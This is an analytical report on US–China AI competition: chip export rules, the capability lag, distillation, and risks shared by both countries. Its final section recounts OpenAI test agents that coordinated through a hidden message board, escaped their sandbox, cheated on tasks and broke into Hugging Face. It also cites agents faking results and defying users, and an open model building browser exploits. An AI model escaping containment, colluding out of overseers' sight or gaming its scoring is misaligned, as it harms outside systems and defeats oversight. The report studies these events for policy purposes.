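The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 and has more memory bandwidth. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and chips that enter the United States on their way to China face a 25% tariff.

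Very few H200s reached the mainland. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. The first deliveries came in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each buyer's US licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld import approval.

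In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead points to a "paucity of orders" from China as it builds up its own chip industry. But the chips Beijing chose to leave in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026, which suggests that Beijing's import policy mattered more than a lack of demand.

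Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which took effect three days later. Its stated aim is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" (quoted in Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

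A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

In 100 days, a cluster of this size could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is enough to train a model the size of Llama 2 70B, but only about a hundredth of what Huawei's Horinger data centre could do in the same time. The limit also applies to linked data centres taken together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between sites.

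National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already in place. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except when the end user has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. Chips used only to recommend products or content to users are exempt from the data centre rule.

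BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it grants. If it refused them all and every operator complied, China would lose the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents it rents, and its share of world compute would fall from about 12% to just under 10%. The loss would be greater for training large models, where rented chips matter most.

The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

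The US government presents the rule as closing a loophole. BIS said that companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in Chinese companies' trade with other countries. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, also in Global Times, quotes the Foreign Ministry as calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

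### Whether the controls work

McGuire argues that the controls preserve the American lead and that Huawei's difficulties prove it. He says China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the lead depends on computing power. He expected the best American chips, then five times as powerful as Huawei's, to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

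His forecast has held up well, even though he probably underestimated Huawei. His central case had the company making 400,000 AI chips in 2025. He also tested a case with 800,000, double the highest public estimates at the time, and Epoch AI now gives that figure for the year. Huawei's output is still under 4% of Nvidia's.

The opposing argument is that the controls push China to build an industry it would otherwise have built more slowly or not at all. James argues that Chinese chips have already taken over the home market and that the H200 arrived too late. CXMT's planned twentyfold increase in HBM capacity over three years and Besi's growing sales in China fit this argument. The controls may help Huawei most in software. Developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make their models run on Ascend chips, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software and its next designs. This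 experience would remain useful to Huawei even if the United States lifted the controls.

Beijing's refusal to let in American chips is also evidence on this side. McGuire thought China was turning away the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, mainly to get permission to buy better ones. That explanation looks less convincing now that Washington has allowed the H200 and Beijing has restricted it too. Beijing may be waiting for even better chips, but it seems willing to give up compute now to depend less on the United States later.

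Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang argued that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues in response that China already depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is investing heavily in its own anyway. This weakens the case for selling. It is hard to tell how much of China's investment the controls caused, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them.

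The two sides are partly measuring different things. Chinese companies can supply a growing share of the chips China uses while the total stays small, as has happened so far. The export controls will very probably preserve the American lead in compute until the end of the decade but make the Chinese chip industry stronger afterwards.

### Electricity and construction

China has enough power and buildings to run far more chips than it can get. At Horinger's figure of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would need about 1.8 gigawatts, roughly what two large nuclear reactors produce. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he attributes the gap mainly to China's lack of chips.

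Plentiful electricity and fast construction cannot replace missing chips, but plentiful electricity makes weaker chips more useful, because an operator can run more of them and accept the higher power consumption. Fast construction would matter most if a large supply of chips suddenly became available, for example if Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong.

### How long the division is likely to last

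The imbalance will probably grow until at least 2028. If Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents that year and still accounts for 80% of Chinese production, China will make about 1.25 million. Nvidia will make close to 100 million. To get a tenth of the combined supply, China would have to import about 9 million, more than 13 times what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. China could keep its present share only if Washington allowed very large sales and Beijing accepted them, or if Huawei made many more chips with slower memory.

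Politics makes this less certain than it would be from production figures alone. Washington loosened its controls in December 2025 and tightened them again eleven months later. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more. A trade truce between the two countries is due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less reliable, because by then China may have its own advanced lithography machines or working stacked processors.

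A third country is unlikely to build a comparable chip industry before then. Under the November rule, factories need a licence to transfer advanced AI chips to designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight note that designers based outside Taiwan and certain groups of countries cannot qualify as authorised, and that this excludes Israeli companies. Other countries can still host large numbers of American chips, but only with Washington's continued permission. American chip companies also depend on a few suppliers in allied countries.

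China would remain a major AI power even with a much smaller share. One million H100-equivalents a year is about twelve times the present capacity of Horinger, which could already train a very large model. The ratio between the two countries could therefore grow well beyond seven to one without making China any less necessary to an agreement.

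## How far apart the leading American and Chinese models are, and how fast others follow

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly as capable as the best American models had been six or seven months earlier, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December. Other estimates from 2026 range from about two to nine months, and some commentators put the gap at a few percent or said it had closed. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests analysts use and how they convert the scores into a gap.

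### Why percentages mislead

The best-known figure for the gap is 2.7%, from Stanford HAI's 2026 index. It is based on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. In March 2026 the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

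This percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. What matters is the difference between two scores, which on the usual chess scale gives the probability that people prefer the higher-rated model:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, that share would stay the same, but the percentage gap between the scores would shrink to 1.6%.

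Two models can differ meaningfully in ability even when people prefer one to the other only 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of the same model, about that often, although the smaller version does quite a bit worse on some tests. Many everyday questions are too easy to show a difference between two good models. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena score may partly reflect adaptation to the website.

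The press made the 2.7% look more dramatic than it was. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compared it with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, which came from different tests with different scales. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) later reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

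The measured gap between an American and a Chinese model can vary widely with the index used. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the ranking company Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, so the Chinese model scored 28% lower. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, uses a fixed early version of an Artificial Analysis index so that he can compare models over time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the same two models scored 368 and 337 on that version in early December, a gap of 8%.

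### The lag in months

The gap is easier to interpret as a lag in months. Analysts measure this lag by finding the first American model that scored at least as high as a new Chinese model and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

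The choice of test can double a single model's measured lag. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) scored every model on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested hacking, programming, science and mathematics in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

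| Test of GLM-5.2 | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All tests combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |

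AISI's short tasks are 70 problems that each require a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability, and each model had five attempts at each problem. The longer test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That American model was seven months older and was not itself at the frontier. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few. Still, both tests suggest that the gap has narrowed, since AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

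Some tests make the gap look small because the models have nearly reached the maximum score. On a set of contest mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. CAISI also tests how well models rewrite programs in another programming language. This test is unpublished, so developers cannot train on it, even by accident. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, GPT-5.5 78% and Claude Mythos Preview 80%. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated programming test. The difference between public and private tests seems to be general. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

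CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, and its estimates of how far Chinese models lag tend to be relatively long. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. But CAISI and Britain's AISI both found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on their main cyber tests, which makes a strong national bias less likely.

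The most serious challenge to these estimates came from Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at designing web pages in Arena's coding comparison. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest American ones on cyber tests, which matter for security.

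Results from the autumn differ. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6–7 months behind on cyber. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the overall lag could grow to nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's fixed index when it came out. Raschka's early index may understate the lag if the best models are already near its limit. The lags he found for leading open-weight models since 2024 are mostly between two and six months, with no clear trend.

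These lags all measure how long ago American developers released models as good as today's Chinese ones, but an agreement depends more on how long China will need to match today's American models. If an American developer makes a sudden advance, the measured lag stays short at first even though the distance has grown. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and matched a model only 3.4 months old, while the leading American model already scored 60. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones since January, with an average gap of 8 points on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about as many points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. AISI also cautions that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

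### Why a sevenfold gap in compute costs only months

A lead of seven to one in compute can produce a short lag because developers everywhere get more compute each year and also learn to use it more efficiently. Suppose that these two improvements together multiply a country's effective compute by the same yearly gain in both countries. China then reaches today's American level once its own effective compute has grown sevenfold:

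lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If efficiency triples every year, the yearly gain is 3.3 × 3 = 9.9, and the lag is

ln 7 ÷ ln 9.9 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

If efficiency improves sixfold instead, the yearly gain is 19.8-fold and the lag is about 8 months. Both rates of efficiency growth are assumptions, but language-model data from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson suggest a similar range, from about 2.3-fold a year for shared techniques to about fivefold a year for the least compute needed to reach a modest score.

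The formula treats the compute ratio as constant, although American chip supply will probably pull further ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* already uses a ratio of 16 to one, which would give a lag of 11 to 15 months. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of the ratio adds only three to four months at these rates of progress.

The formula also assumes, not quite accurately, that both countries use their compute in the same way, share every new technique at once and advance smoothly. American developers keep some techniques secret and hold some models back, so their best internal model may be well ahead of the best public one. They can also use their models to speed up their own research, which Epoch AI expects to matter more in the next few years. Leaving out these factors makes the formula's predicted lag too short. Yet the observed lag of six or seven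 months is even shorter, so something must be helping Chinese developers stay closer than the ratio of total compute suggests they would.

Part of the answer is that training a strong model takes only a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Huawei's Horinger data centre could do that in less than three days at the rate assumed earlier. Epoch AI estimates, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, and they also need chips to serve customers. A country short of chips can give a few developers enough for large training runs by cutting back elsewhere, for example by serving fewer users. The shortage then affects experiments and customers before it affects the best model's test scores.

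### Copying and distillation

Copying probably explains most of the rest. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asked how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up. Such developers can invent better methods, imitate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

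Companies with more compute are at least as well placed to invent new methods as those with less. DeepSeek has found ways to train models more cheaply, and a shortage of chips is a strong incentive to look for them. But testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and many of the most important ones came from OpenAI and Google. The leading American companies can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

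Imitation is faster than discovery because a follower that knows a method works can avoid many failed experiments. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, several other developers had their own within months. A follower still has to find the details and complete a new training run, which might take three months, while the leaders keep advancing. The leaders also read Chinese papers, so imitation helps both sides.

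Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. If the stronger model shows its reasoning steps, the answers include them, so the developer's model can learn more per token than it would from ordinary web text. Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. Epoch AI puts the figure at about 4 billion tokens for DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

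Distillation works best when the student is large or the skill is narrow. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9%. The smallest model still reached 83.9% on an easier mathematics test, so a follower can look almost equal on one test even when it is far behind on another.

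Epoch AI cautiously concludes that distillation can substitute for having several times as much compute, but probably not ten times as much. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, China's effective compute disadvantage falls from a factor of 7 to about 2.3, and the formula gives a lag of three to four months. The observed lag lies between this and the eight to ten months the formula gives without distillation.

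ChinaTalk's estimate supports the same conclusion. It puts China 6–7 months behind the United States now, and 13–14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow the Americans. By this estimate, following cuts the lag by about half. ChinaTalk prefers to call this "drafting", a cycling term for riding behind the leader to face less wind. The term covers distillation, but also the use of proven methods, training materials from the same suppliers, and stolen secrets.

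How much Chinese developers rely on following American ones affects whether the United States needs an agreement with China. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the American lead might hardly change. The United States could then regulate its own companies without a deal. The argument is strongest for a delay of some months. Chinese developers would advance more slowly without an American model to follow, but after a long enough pause they would catch up. The argument also depends on how much of China's progress comes from following, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

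### The accusations and the replies

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers distil American models without permission. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want Washington to regulate the practice. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

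Much of the public evidence of distillation is circumstantial. Ostrovsky (2026) mentions in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that when users asked a DeepSeek model to identify itself, it answered that it was ChatGPT. Distillation could cause this, but so could training on ordinary web text, which contains many conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder considers Kimi K3's weak cyber results further support for the accusation. They would fit a model that learned from Claude's answers to everyday requests and had little access to Claude's hacking skills. But a developer that focused on popular coding tasks without copying anyone would get similar results.

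Even if the accusations are true, distillation cannot be the whole explanation. To become good at long tasks, a model also has to practise them and learn from its successes and failures, and Chinese developers have to build the equipment for this themselves. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying Chinese models are copies.

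A better test of how much distillation matters is now under way. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and American developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning steps. If distillation matters as much as ChinaTalk says, the lag should grow over the following year. But the November restrictions on rented chips should also slow Chinese developers, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. A growing lag would therefore not show which measure had worked.

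### How long everyone else has to wait

The same reasoning gives a rough waiting time for developers in other countries. Suppose that a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. A developer who can afford only 10²⁵ operations has to wait until efficiency has improved 50-fold. The developer's compute does not grow in this example, so the yearly gain includes only efficiency:

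- at 3 times a year: ln 50 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years
- at 6 times a year: ln 50 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.2 years

About 3,500 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, under the same assumptions as for Horinger. Many companies and governments could pay for a cluster of that size. The wait is shorter if their budgets grow or chips get cheaper.

The wait can also be much shorter for a developer that builds on others' work. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index less than seven months after Grok 4's release, with about an 86th of the training compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so this comparison overstates the normal rate of progress. But Stanford HAI reports another example, OLMo 3.1 Think from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and comparable results on several tests. A wait of two to four years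 is therefore closer to an upper limit for skills that public tests measure. It may be more realistic for new skills that no other developer has shown how to train.

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can use it as soon as they download it. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. On that schedule, a user in a third country would have been at most 11 days behind Moonshot's own customers, and would have trailed the American frontier by at most the Chinese lag plus those 11 days. If the best open-weight model is four to seven months behind the American frontier, everyone who can run it is no further behind than that.

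Many people use these models. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since most Claude users do not go through it. The models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at its long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The largest models need a data centre, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

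A company that runs a closed model can monitor its users, ban them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's parameters. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to develop working exploits when the task had no obvious criminal purpose.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment that showed the danger is real. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used security fixes for Firefox to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's source code but had not yet sent them to users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders, like everyone else, had months of warning that an open-weight model would soon be able to do this.

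Downloading a model does not give people the compute or expertise to build a better one, so they depend on a few companies to keep releasing new models, and those companies can change their policies. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently moved towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. American companies publish some models too, including Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places 175 days behind the frontier. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, other countries would again have to wait for cheaper training or rely on weaker open models.

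Developers outside the United States and China are behind, but not hopelessly so. In March 2026 the best model from the French company Mistral had 1,416 points on Arena, 87 fewer than the American leader and 48 fewer than the best Chinese model. At that gap, people would prefer the American model to Mistral's in about 62% of comparisons. The top American model of February 2025 had 1,405 points, so Mistral was at most about 13 months behind on this measure, although the gap is probably larger on harder tests. Few other countries come this close. In Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, France, Canada and the United Kingdom have only one each. Mistral was only slightly further behind the best Chinese model on Arena than that model was behind the American leader, so chat ratings alone give little reason to limit an agreement to the United States and China.

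## Which severe risks threaten both countries

A two-party agreement has to address dangers that give each government its own reason to act. A risk is shared in this sense if the harm crosses borders, neither state gains from that harm, and neither can prevent it alone.

The third condition separates shared risks from problems that both countries happen to have. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that AI's effects on children, jobs and education may be the easiest subjects for the two governments to discuss. That is plausible, but each government can deal with most of these effects through its own laws and schools, without an agreement with the other.

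The second condition applies to the harm, not to the activity that causes it. Neither state gains from an accident, but both gain from building stronger models quickly, so they could agree completely about a danger and still refuse to slow down.

| Risk | Crosses borders? | Neither state gains? | Neither can prevent it alone? | Evidence of a shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by non-state groups | Yes | Yes, with few exceptions | Yes | Strong |
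| AI agents outside their developers' control | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the US can prevent more | Moderate |
| AI errors in a military crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| One state's deliberate use of AI against the other | Yes | No | No, the attacker could refrain | Weak |

### AI agents outside their developers' control

An AI agent that escapes from a test can attack computers in any country over the internet. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

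OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The agents rarely gave up, even though OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks and some of those may have no solution.

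The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and noticed the message board, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board was.

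The agents had a new message board by the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login credentials they had found on the public internet. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

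Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and doing so did not improve their scores. Most of them had already found the answers to their tasks by cheating. They expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers, and METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

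METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The exact counts may therefore be somewhat wrong, but the attack itself is not in doubt, because the victim, Hugging Face, recorded it independently. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

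Both companies are American, so this attack does not show harm crossing a border, but a later one does. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Other developers' agents have also misbehaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Not all of these cases were break-ins, and faking a result may harm nobody outside the company.

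Harm could also spread through shared software. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or software packages. If they had, people in many countries could have downloaded the altered files before anyone noticed.

Neither government can prevent such accidents alone, but the United States can prevent more of them. Suppose that in a given year American developers have a 7% chance of causing an accident that harms both countries, and Chinese developers a 1% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

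1 − (0.93 × 0.99) ≈ 7.9%

In this hypothetical example, the risk would fall to 1% if the United States made its own developers perfectly safe, but only to 7% if China did the same. As long as the most capable agents are American, China depends more on American safeguards than the United States does on Chinese ones. This difference may shrink, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

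The evidence that AI agents escape control is strong, although none of the incidents behind it comes close to a permanent loss of control. The evidence that both governments want to act on the problem is only moderate, mainly because Beijing took it up recently.

### Whether a Chinese model helped contain the attack

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face attack. She says this shows the importance of international cooperation.

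Hugging Face's own account supports a narrower claim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and, within hours instead of days, established the order of events, identified which credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. In the later reconstruction that Schneier quotes, the company also credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with helping it decipher most of the agents' encrypted commands.

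Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack, not to contain it. To stop the attack, the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, and it does not credit any model with these steps. GLM-5.2 may have helped indirectly by showing which credentials to replace. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) also goes too far in stating that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach. A language model did help detect it, but Hugging Face does not name that model.

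The episode was not cooperation between countries either, because Hugging Face could use an open-weight model without asking Z.ai or Beijing. Sherman's main point is sounder. If Washington had banned Chinese models, an American company would have lost the tool it used when American models refused to help. But GLM-5.2's compliance with such requests, which CAISI also found in its tests, makes it useful to attackers too.

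### Attacks by non-state groups

A terrorist or criminal group could use a model from either country against targets in both. An engineered disease would spread through travel whatever the group intended, and the damage from a cyberattack could spread through trade. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that an attack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic. Americans would then face shortages even if no American computers were attacked.

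Neither government gains from such attacks, except when one shelters a group because it attacks only the other country, as may happen with criminal hackers. This is less likely with biological weapons, because nobody can keep an epidemic inside one country.

The third condition also holds because of the safety arbitrage that Chan describes. If one country's models refuse a dangerous request, attackers can try the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a recent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused to help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. In this case the United States depends on Chinese safeguards at least as much as China depends on American ones, because the most widely used open-weight models are Chinese.

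Each government also has reasons to act regardless of the other's goodwill. Xiao reports that the chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks. She thinks this area offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She also reports that an American executive order and a presidential memorandum from June address the malicious use of advanced AI.

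The evidence of a shared interest is therefore strong, but the size of the danger is less certain, especially for biology. Getting a model to answer a forbidden question does not show that an amateur could use the answer to make a weapon. The evidence is better for cyberattacks, because AISI's simulated attacks and the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI reported show that open-weight models can already carry out a substantial part of an attack.

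### AI errors in a military crisis

An AI system could contribute in at least two ways to a war that neither government wants. A military system could report an attack that is not happening or mistake a harmless object for a threat. A civilian AI agent could also break into a sensitive network by accident, and the victim could mistake the break-in for an enemy operation. Xiao describes both and adds that distrust makes them more dangerous, because governments may have little time and information to tell a failure from an attack.

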